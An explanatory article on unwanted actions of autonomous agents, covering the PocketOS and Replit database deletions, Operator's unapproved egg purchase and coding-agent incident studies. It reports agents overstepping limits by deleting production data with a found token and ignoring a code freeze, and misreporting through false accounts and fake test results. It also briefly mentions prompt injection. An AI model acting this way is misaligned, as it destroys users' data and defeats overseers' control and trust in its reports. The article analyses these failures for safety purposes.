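# Glitches and unwanted actions of autonomous agents, and the consequences of over-reliance on them

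## What counts as an unwanted action of an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions toward a goal and carries them out without a person deciding each one. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots, drones and programs that shop or write code for their users. Such agents occasionally take unwanted actions, such as stopping in a live traffic lane, deleting the wrong folder or paying for goods that nobody ordered. An action is unwanted if the person who delegated the task did not ask for it and would have refused it, whether or not any part malfunctioned. Unwanted actions tend to do more damage where people have stopped watching the agent. One reason people stop is over-reliance, which means depending on a system more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies.

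### Agents, autonomy and delegation

A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent. It maps a room, plans a path and steers around the chairs, and its owner decides little more than when it starts. A survey drone flies a grid over a field, corrects for wind and returns home when its battery runs low. The usual design for a software agent today is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model reads the task and writes a request to a tool, such as a browser or a file system. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to write the next request. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or when somebody stops it.

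OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, as a preview in January 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the agent views web pages through screenshots, acts on them by mouse and keyboard, and hands control back to the user when it gets stuck.

The degree of autonomy is how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, uses this measure to sort cases into two bands. At low autonomy, the user takes part in each contribution the system makes. At high autonomy, the agent leads, and the user only hands over the task, approves proposals or looks at the result. An agent that asks permission before every purchase can therefore still count as highly autonomous. The degree of autonomy also depends on how people deploy the machine. A drone has very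 little autonomy while a pilot steers each turn, and much more when the pilot uploads a route and leaves the drone to fly it unsupervised.

To delegate is to give an agent a task and the means to carry it out, such as an account, a payment card, permission to change files, or the freedom to move around a room. These means usually allow the agent to do more than the task requires.

Human oversight means that people can monitor an agent, approve or refuse its actions, stop it, or reverse what it did. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes several of these measures. Operator should ask a person for approval before it makes a purchase or sends an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, a "watch mode" pauses the agent when the user goes inactive or leaves the page. Reversal is harder to build in. OpenAI found 13 troublesome errors when it ran the model without safeguards on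 100 everyday prompts. A user could have undone eight within minutes, but the other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

### From fault to harm, and harm without a fault

Engineers of dependable computers have long distinguished between several things that people call "a glitch". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as a defect, an error as the wrong internal state that the defect produces, and a failure as the wrong behaviour that others encounter. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes how activation turns a fault into an error, propagation turns the error into a failure, and the failure of one part can cause a fault in the next.

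Failure can lead to harm, but doesn't always. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) defines harm as "physical, psychological or other form of damage to third-parties". Read literally, this excludes the user, who is often the first to lose money or data when a delegated task goes wrong, so it makes more sense to count damage to anyone. The taxonomy also usefully distinguishes actual harm, which public sources state has occurred, from potential harm, which they suggest was reasonably likely.

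A small case shows the whole chain. In the Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator to find him a cheaper internet plan. It came back with one for $13 a month. The provider's page in fact showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current bill. The fault was a weakness in reading screens, which lay dormant until a page with a minus sign activated it. The error was the wrong price in whatever record the model kept of the task, and the failure was the wrong price in its answer. No harm followed, because Fowler was paying $68, found $13 suspiciously low and looked at the browser window himself. (With a trained model, "defect" is a looser notion than with ordinary software, since there is no faulty line of code that an engineer could point to.)

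Many unwanted actions happen when every part of an agent works as designed but the instruction, the permissions or the setting is wrong. For example, someone might ask an agent to clear out old drafts in a shared folder, and it might delete a colleague's drafts too. The search and delete commands both worked, but the instruction didn't specify whose drafts to delete, and the agent had permission to delete everyone's. Neither problem would have mattered much without the other. With physical machines, the setting can make a correctly executed action dangerous. A robot arm that swings safely in an empty cage could hit someone if it made the same programmed movement in a corridor.

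The narrow sense of "fault", which excludes loose instructions and missing cages, is more useful. An engineer could call a loose instruction a fault in the specification and a missing cage a fault in the installation, but the word would then cover every case by definition. It would no longer help anyone tell a broken sensor from a badly worded request, and those two problems need different repairs.

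*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unintended behavior" of agents that operate computers as one that is unsafe, departs from what the user meant, and arises from harmless instructions in a harmless environment. In its leading example, the task is to set up a restricted account for remote login. Slightly ambiguous wording leads the agent to enable password login for the entire machine, which weakens the security the user was trying to tighten. According to Jones and colleagues, such behavior commonly arises when instructions omit a requirement or a limit, or when delegation leaves the agent too much discretion.

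Jones and colleagues also exclude ordinary mistakes from their definition, such as when an agent correctly infers that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. They argue that better models will probably make fewer such slips but may still misread users' intentions. This is a fair way to set research priorities but less convincing as a general definition, because the file's owner would have refused the deletion either way. The definition also relies on the agent's written reasoning to distinguish a slip from a plan, and Jones and colleagues concede that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at the action. Slips therefore count as unwanted actions too.

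### Misuse, attack and wrong advice

OpenAI sorts the risks of Operator by whether the user asks for something harmful, the model makes a harmful mistake, or a website works against the user. The first case is misuse rather than an unwanted action. If a swindler has an agent write to hundreds of lonely people, the victims would have refused, but the agent is doing what the person who delegated the task asked for.

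Attacks by outsiders are harder to exclude from the definition of an unwanted action. The best-known kind is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or a message and the model treats it as an instruction. The person who delegated the task did not ask for the result and would certainly have refused it, so the definition, read literally, covers it. An attack differs from other unwanted actions because somebody wanted the outcome and worked to bring it about. Defences against a person who adapts to them differ from defences against accidents, which seems reason enough to treat attacks separately.

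Wrong advice differs from an unwanted action because a person decides whether to act on it. Operator's advice about a $13 internet plan was a failure, but Fowler would have had to switch contracts himself. The distinction is less clear when an agent asks for approval, because a person who has read only the agent's own summary is acting on its advice, and the agent then carries out the action.

### Where unintentional harm starts

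*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary for the purpose of tracing a harmful agent back to the account that runs it. The paper calls the person or firm that builds and deploys an agent its operator. It counts harm as unintentional when the operator did not seek it, regardless of how severe it is or who is ultimately responsible. It then divides unintentional harm by source, with invented examples.

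One classification attributes some unwanted actions to the agent and others to its operator. The agent may misread its goals, act beyond its competence, or pursue a stand-in measure too zealously. For example, a customer-retention agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. Problems on the operator's side include bad configuration, endless retry loops and overly broad mandates, such as "resolve all complaints". For example, a badly configured price-monitoring agent sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service and slows it down for everyone else.

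An agent's errors can be hard to separate from its operator's. The instruction "reduce cancellations" limits the agent's methods no more than "resolve all complaints" does, yet Chocron and colleagues attribute the first case to the agent and the second to the operator. One workable test is whether a competent employee given the same instruction would have known better. Most would know not to harass customers, which supports attributing the retention case to the agent, but few could guess an unstated limit on queries.

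The environment-side class has a different problem, which is that it covers only attacks. Chocron and colleagues list prompt injection and poisoned inputs, as when a browsing agent reads a planted instruction and starts sending data to a stranger. They acknowledge that in such a case "the external attacker is the proximate cause". An environmental cause becomes an attack when somebody plants content to redirect the agent, and all their examples meet that condition. This does no harm when tracing accounts, since the innocent operator's account is still the one to find. But a study of accidents also needs a place for environmental causes that involve no attacker, such as a confusing checkout page, glare on a camera, or a child who steps forward. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging the safety of agents' recorded runs, accommodates such cases better. It lists environmental observation and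 external entities as separate families of risk source, and it classifies the source of a risk independently of how the agent's behaviour goes wrong and what damage results.

### The eggs

Fowler's other errand for Operator went worse. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave his address. He also logged it in to his grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to the delivery service Instacart, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later his phone showed a card payment of $31.43: $13.19 for the eggs, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, $3 for priority, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator had not asked for permission, and it reported the total as $19.68.

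Operator's purchase of the eggs was an unwanted action and, in the engineering sense, also a failure. Fowler had asked it to find eggs, and the price was more than double what it had already found. The request did mention delivery and come with an address, and Fowler then gave Operator permission to fill a basket, which could suggest that he wanted it to buy them. But OpenAI's own rule required confirmation before a purchase, even if the user wanted one. The company told the Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards.

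The cause of the purchase is less clear. The model may have taken buying as part of the job. It may just as well have gone into the checkout to see the full price, as Fowler had allowed at the other shop, and pressed the wrong button. A log with the screenshots and the text the model produced before the final click would help a lot in telling these explanations apart, though such text may not faithfully reflect the model's workings. The log would also show whether the approval prompt got lost or never existed. OpenAI's statement that Operator "occasionally" does not send confirmations suggests that the prompt never existed, as do its test results from before the release. On 607 tasks, the model asked for a needed confirmation 92% of the time on average, so it failed to ask about one time in twelve. The delegation was also part of the cause, since the login for searching prices also allowed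 the agent to pay.

A working prompt might not have fully protected Fowler. If it had shown the agent's own figure of $19.68, he would have based his decision on wrong advice.

### The kick

On 1 June 2026, Children's Day in China, a G1 humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree performed martial arts in a blue wig at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes a video in which the robot throws punches, turns in a circle and kicks a boy standing close by. The boy doubles over, and the robot steps back and stands still. He was not seriously hurt, according to Shanghai Daily, cited in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*.

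When a robot kicked a boy during a martial arts show in China, the action was unwanted, but the robot may not have been acting autonomously. Citing Chinese media, *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), from the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times (自由時報), states that the park's manager was controlling the robot at the time, with no cordon and nobody keeping order. The parents also said that staff were handling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state broadcaster RT en Español. Notizie.it's *Cina, robot colpisce un bambino con un calcio nello stomaco* cautions that the claim of remote control had no official confirmation. Lim's (2026) account in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* differs somewhat, describing shows in which people program the moves in advance and robots that are still poor at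 noticing and avoiding sudden changes around them.

These accounts allow three readings. If a person triggered the kick, the robot was a tool and the accident was a human misjudgement. If a person started a stored routine, the robot had a little autonomy, perhaps only enough to keep its balance, and every part may have worked as designed, but the setting lacked a barrier. The kick was an unwanted action of an autonomous agent in the full sense only if the robot chose its moves from what it sensed. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) includes a remark by engineers that the robot functioned "as intended", which fits the first two readings equally well.

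Common industry practice makes the third reading the least likely. A manager at another amusement park told the magazine China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) that beginners learn to run such robots by remote control very easily, and that the industry has no common safety standard (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The magazine also reports that a robot kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth at a science museum in Xiangyang in November 2025. The museum said that the person controlling it had misjudged the safe distance and misoperated the robot.

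In the Urumqi case, matching the controller's record of button presses against the video second by second would show whether a person ordered the kick or only started the routine. The robot's own log would show which program was running and whether any sensor reading could have changed it. Neither the park nor the authorities have helped much. *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) reports that the park hung up when the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily called on 3 June, and that staff at the city offices responsible for it said the people in charge were busy.

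## How a single error becomes harm

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was Cursor, a code editor that can run commands by itself, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds.

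Most of the details come from Crane's post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he wrote the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, published its account four days after the deletion, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Cursor's account is missing, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Tom's Hardware's report on the recovery, noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement.

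### From a login problem to an empty database

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software where mistakes should be harmless, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Crane doesn't give details, but presumably a key or password was not the one a service expected. Rather than report the problem, the agent set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a kind of virtual disk, on Railway's servers.

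Stopping to ask would have prevented the deletion. The model had a written rule against destructive commands that nobody had requested, but as Crane quotes it, the rule covers "git commands", which belong to a tool for keeping versions of code, and the deletion wasn't one of those. A better-worded rule might have helped, but nothing would have forced the model to follow it. An approval prompt that showed the command would have let a person refuse it. Crane complains that Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive commands, but he doesn't say whether his settings required approval for each one.

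To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that shows a program is authorized to use a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it also allowed every other operation on the account. He writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but concedes that the easiest route through Railway's menus produced a token with more permissions than the work required.

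A token that worked only in staging would have stopped the agent, and so would storing the token where the agent couldn't read it. Railway's correction answers only part of Crane's complaint. The workspace and project tokens on Abdelwahab's list limit where a token works, but he mentions no limit on what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the live service, even a project token might have permitted the deletion.

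The agent then sent a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out at once. The request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show that it held production data. Railway delayed deletions made on its dashboard by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, but it had no such delay for requests that programs sent through its API. The same delay there would have made the incident only a nuisance, and Railway added it within days.

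The deletion also erased the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as stating that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy he could access was three months old. A recent backup with a different provider would have limited the loss to a few hours or a day of bookings.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, publicly on X within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible. By then it was Saturday, and customers were arriving to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway later told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed somebody was already working on the ticket (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating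 Guardrails*, 2026). Cooper and Crane both confirm in Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026) that the restoration took 30 minutes once Cooper stepped in. Most of the harm to the rental firms therefore built up while they waited, and someone picking up the ticket on Friday could have prevented much of it.

### How much data came back

Railway probably recovered all the deleted data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data" and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. He says the agent's request had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane himself announced the recovery within about two days of the deletion, and Tom's Hardware describes it as "apparently in full".

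Other reports conflict with this. Techzine states that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from the past few months, and Chandler, writing on 4 May, describes the company as still restoring from the three-month-old backup, with gaps in its data. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which his later posts superseded, and Chandler's article also quotes Railway as saying it had restored the data. Crane and Railway, the two parties with direct knowledge, agree that the data was restored, and Crane, who had contacted lawyers, had little reason to flatter Railway. Neither has published a count of records before and after, so a small loss remains possible.

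### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken, wrote "I violated every principle I was given", and explained that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and many headlines presented it the same way.

A language model generates such a reply word by word from the preceding text, which in this case would have included the rules, the commands already run and a question from an upset user. The software keeps no record of the reason for the deletion, so the model could not look it up. Nothing ensures that its answer matches the computation that led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning that they tend to produce what the user seems to want.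 A user who has just lost a database and asks why is therefore likely to get an apology.

Parts of the reply are still useful because they can be checked against a log, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before the deletion. The guess about staging can't be checked this way. It is plausible and may be right, but it would be just as plausible if the model had never represented the difference between staging and production.

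Such accounts can be false, as an earlier case shows. In 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database, produced a similar admission (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and told the customer that he could not roll the database back. He tried anyway and got his data back (Vanlightly).

An experiment would provide better evidence than an interview. Engineers could restore the agent to its state just before the deletion, run it from there a few hundred times and count how often it deletes the volume. They could then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the rule or a label marking the volume as production, and see whether the count drops. Nobody has published such a test for PocketOS.

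### Layers of defence

Asking only why an agent made an error leaves out most of what led to the harm. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000), compared an organisation's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice stops most dangers but has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason distinguished active failures, unsafe acts by whoever is operating the system, from latent conditions, weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier.

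On this view the deletion was the active failure, and the broad token, the missing delay and the shared disk were latent conditions. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* analyses the case in much the same way. It counts four failures: excessive permissions, no confirmation step, backups beside the data and no required human approval. (It also calls the deletion command unauthenticated, which is a mistake. The request carried a valid token, and that is why it worked.)

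Layered safeguards are appealing partly because their miss rates multiply when they fail independently. If four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. PocketOS had nothing like that protection because its layers weren't independent. Its database and backups sat on one disk, so a single deletion erased both.

The picture of holes that line up by chance also fits agents less well. When the agent lacked permission, it looked for a token until it found one. Critics suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, and Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age, *Gone in 9 seconds*). That is a fair description but a weak defence, because a program built to get past obstacles will tend to find whatever holes exist. A safeguard that relies on nobody looking in a certain file therefore protects less well against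 an agent than against a hurried employee.

### Missing constraints

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control and rejects the idea of an accident as a chain of failures. A system needs constraints on what its parts may do together, and accidents happen when nobody enforces those constraints adequately. The system can be dangerous even when every part meets its specification. The person or program controlling a process also works from a model of it, and accidents often begin where that model is wrong.

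Most of the PocketOS case fits this description. The token worked as intended, and the API deleted the volume, as Abdelwahab writes, just as it would have for an engineer's script. The missing constraint was something like "nobody permanently destroys production data without a person confirming it". The dashboard nearly enforced this, but the API did not, because its designers could assume that a person had thought about a script before it ran. That assumption became unsafe, without any change to Railway's code, when agents started to write their own requests.

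Several assumptions about the process were wrong at once. Crane believed the token could manage only domains. The agent, if its later text is right, assumed the volume belonged to staging. Cooper's first response to Crane was that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

It had already happened eleven days earlier. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer describes deleting one of two conflicting volumes with the same API call, then realising that it held the production data. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a duplicate thread, a Railway employee replied that the API deletes permanently and without a grace period, as the documentation stated. The customer describes the mistake as their own and mentions no agent. This is the best evidence for Leveson's reading, because the danger was there whether a person or a program sent the request.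 Railway had a clear warning, yet the call still worked the same way on 24 April, which also shows a failure of feedback, a part of control in her theory. Cooper says that improvements were already in development.

Leveson's account doesn't excuse the agent. Deleting a disk to fix a login problem is wrong by any standard, so at least one part did fail. The automatic classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) goes to the other extreme, listing the AI as the main cause and the problem as "lack of capability or robustness". A more capable model might well have asked first, but the customer on the forum presumably knew what production data was and still lost it.

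Both theories are hard to refute because they are easy to apply after an accident, when anyone can see which hole or which constraint mattered. They are more useful beforehand, when they lead to different questions. Someone counting layers at PocketOS in March might have included the backups as one. Leveson's method would have required asking what prevented a single command from destroying both the data and the backups, which would have shown that nothing did. Both theories lead to much the same remedies, chiefly narrower permissions and a way to undo actions.

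### The arithmetic of long tasks

The PocketOS agent went wrong at one step of a routine job. The longer an agent works alone, the more steps it takes. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. For 100 steps, that is only 37% if each step succeeds 99% of the time, and 90% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An agent that has mistaken production for staging may make ten errors in a row because of that one misunderstanding. When errors cluster like this, more runs are error-free, so the 37% figure underestimates how many runs succeed for an agent whose steps are 99% reliable on average. The formula also treats every error as fatal, though many are easy to repair.

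Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that a version of this simple model nevertheless fits real data quite well. He used results from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents on software and research tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute of that human time. Each agent then has a half-life *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its success rate on a task of length *t* is 2 to the power −*t*/*h*. He noted that it was unknown whether the pattern would hold for other sets of tasks.

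At a success rate of 80%, the model gives *t*/*h* = log₂(1.25), or about 0.32. If an agent's failure rate is constant, the tasks it can complete with 80% reliability should therefore be about a third as long as those it can complete with 50% reliability. This prediction is simple to check and should hold however good or bad the agent is.

METR's May 2026 figures for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, don't fit a constant failure rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR puts the model's 80% length at 3 hours 6 minutes and its 50% length at 16 hours or more. Given the 80% figure, a constant rate would predict a 50% length of about 9.6 hours. The model thus does better on long tasks than its record on shorter ones would suggest.

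Varying difficulty could explain this without any change in how agents fail. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. Its overall success rate falls to 80% at about 44 minutes and to 50% at about 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15, even though its failure rate on each kind of task is constant. The hard tasks pull down the average at short task lengths, and at longer ones nearly all the successes come from the easy kind.

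Self-correction is another candidate. An agent that catches and repairs nine out of ten errors cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1%, which accounts for the difference between the 37% and 90% success rates above. But if it catches the same share of errors at every task length, its half-life increases and the ratio stays at 0.32. Correction lowers the ratio only if it works better on long tasks, perhaps because they offer more chances to run a test and notice that something broke. Ord saw a hint of this in the human results, where success fell more slowly with task length than a constant error rate implies, and suggested that people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

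Correcting an error helps only while the damage is reversible, and the attempt can itself cause damage. For example, the PocketOS agent was trying to repair something when it deleted the volume. Abdelwahab says that after making a mistake, an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse, whereas a person would stop and ask for help.

The mismatch with Ord's model may also be partly an artefact of measurement. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the 50% figure is right at that limit. If the true value were nearer 10 hours, the constant rate would fit. Results from one AI model are not enough to reject Ord's model, but they make extrapolating from it risky.

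For unattended work, the most important extrapolation is to short tasks and high reliability. If the failure rate stays constant throughout a task, an agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 14 minutes. If the low ratio is real, the tasks would probably have to be even shorter, because more of the failures would occur on short tasks. Most failures would be harmless, such as a program that doesn't run. How many do damage depends on what the agent can access, and the agent at PocketOS could access a token that opened the whole account.

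## Software agents that exceed or misread their task

Coding agents work on their users' files, usually with the users' own permissions, and the people they harm often report the damage publicly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and sorts them by cause. Five of its categories cover errors a model makes without any attacker: pursuing the wrong goal, widening the scope of the task, using a tool wrongly, ignoring an instruction, and losing an instruction during a long session.

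### Five failures

An agent pursues the wrong goal when it does something other than what the user asked. In one report, a user asked an agent to archive some files and the agent deleted them.

An agent widens the scope of its task when it takes the right kind of action but applies it to more than the user meant. One agent had permission to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the code in the project. This can look the same afterwards as pursuing the wrong goal, since both cases ended in missing files. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether doing less of the same thing would have been right. Deleting fewer files would have satisfied this user, but not the user whose agent pursued the wrong goal.

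In wrong tool use, an agent has the right task and the right target but issues a command that does something else. One agent tried to delete a file named ~ (a tilde). On a command line, a bare tilde stands for the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead.

An agent ignores an instruction when it acts against one that is still in the text the model reads. Accident reports rarely show that the instruction was still there, so the clearest example comes from an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Their email agent received a message repeating that it must not act without approval, but it still deleted emails afterwards in 13 of 100 sessions.

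An agent can also lose an instruction during a long session. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session approaches this limit, the software around the model usually has it write a summary, discards the earlier text and continues from the summary. This is called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent continues without it.

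Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, had an accident of this kind with the agent OpenClaw in February 2026. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent "lost my original instruction" (Windows Central, *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it tried to delete emails. Yue was not sure of the cause. She had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

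### The 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Zhong and colleagues found 205 of them in GitHub issues, the public pages where users report bugs to developers. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). These numbers probably reflect how many people use each product and where they complain as much as how safe it is.

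The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels. An agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. They classed 158 reports as incidents, which involved confirmed harm; 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a method of attack; and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws without a demonstrated impact.

The counts per cause use all 290 reports. A report can have several causes, so it may be counted in more than one row. The "harness" is the ordinary software that executes the model's requests and determines when to ask the user for approval.

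| Cause | Reports, out of 290 |
| --- | --- |
| **Model, any cause** | **168** |
| Wrong goal | 76 |
| Wrong scope | 50 |
| Incorrect tool use | 27 |
| Ignored instruction | 38 |
| Instruction lost in compaction | 28 |
| Instruction planted by an attacker | 21 |
| **Harness, any cause** | **218** |
| Guardrails that failed | 147 |
| Fixed access rules that did not suit the task | 130 |
| **User's review, any cause** | **105** |
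| Actions approved automatically | 80 |
| Approval prompts that did not show the effect | 31 |

An agent assigned the first label to about two thirds of the reports, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between wrong goals and wrong tool use is large enough to take seriously.

Zhong and colleagues assessed consequences using only the 207 incidents and exploits. Where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. The false accounts included made-up test results and invented steps for recovering data. Zhong and colleagues call this lying, but a report can show only that a statement was false, not that the model represented the truth and stated something else.

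Among cases where the outcome for the data is known, 40% were unrecoverable, with all of the data lost in 23% and part of it in 17%. The damage was easy to repair in 31%, for instance by restoring an earlier version of the code, and took the user substantial effort in 29%. In 42% of cases, harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords.

Users were much better than agents at noticing damage. Where the user's awareness is known, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. The 83% is probably too high, since people who never notice a missing file don't report it. Asking an agent whether everything went well seems a poor check. In one report, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

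### How often compaction drops a rule

Yue's accident prompted the email experiment by Wang and colleagues. They gave an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, tools to list, read and delete emails. The agent was supposed to suggest deletions but wait for permission before deleting anything. After about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted the session. The agent then received a scripted message, such as "continue", that did not give it permission to delete anything. The researchers ran 100 sessions, using 20 random starting points for each of five versions of the message.

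The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37%).

Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Those 13 count as ignored instructions, though the summaries may have contributed. The agents that received the reminder worked from the same summaries as those that didn't, and in one session the summary had redescribed the whole job as deleting promotional and spam emails.

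The same researchers then planted instructions in longer conversations of several kinds and checked whether the summaries kept them. On average, 17% of the instructions survived. In one set of conversations, about 90% survived when the conversations were only 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as they got longer. Most of the models writing the summaries were small, so it is unclear whether the leading models do better.

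Software agents can lose their instructions during compaction, when earlier parts of a session are summarized to save space. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two other frontier models on long tasks, including one with three written rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

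Salle and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can recover much of what it forgets by rereading its own files. The half-finished program shows what the agent is building, but a ban on touching a certain folder usually exists only in the conversation. This also makes the loss hard to spot. For the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to compare, forcing earlier compaction barely changed the task scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that compaction was harmless.

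### Replit and the freeze that was only a sentence

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. In July 2025 he was building an app with Replit's agent by "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and letting a model write it. He enjoyed it at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that by day seven he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan, and quotes him calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used.

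On 18 July Lemkin complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Then he found that it had deleted his database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had run destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. SaaStr and others repeat the agent's explanation that it "panicked", but this is evidence as weak as the PocketOS "confession".

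The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Replit had no switch to block changes, so the freeze depended on the model following that instruction. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it seconds after he posted online that such freezes were impossible to enforce.

A second weakness was that Replit at the time used the same database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports. Lemkin writes that it never occurred to him that they could share one. With separate test and production databases, the commands the agent ran during the freeze would have destroyed test data instead of production data.

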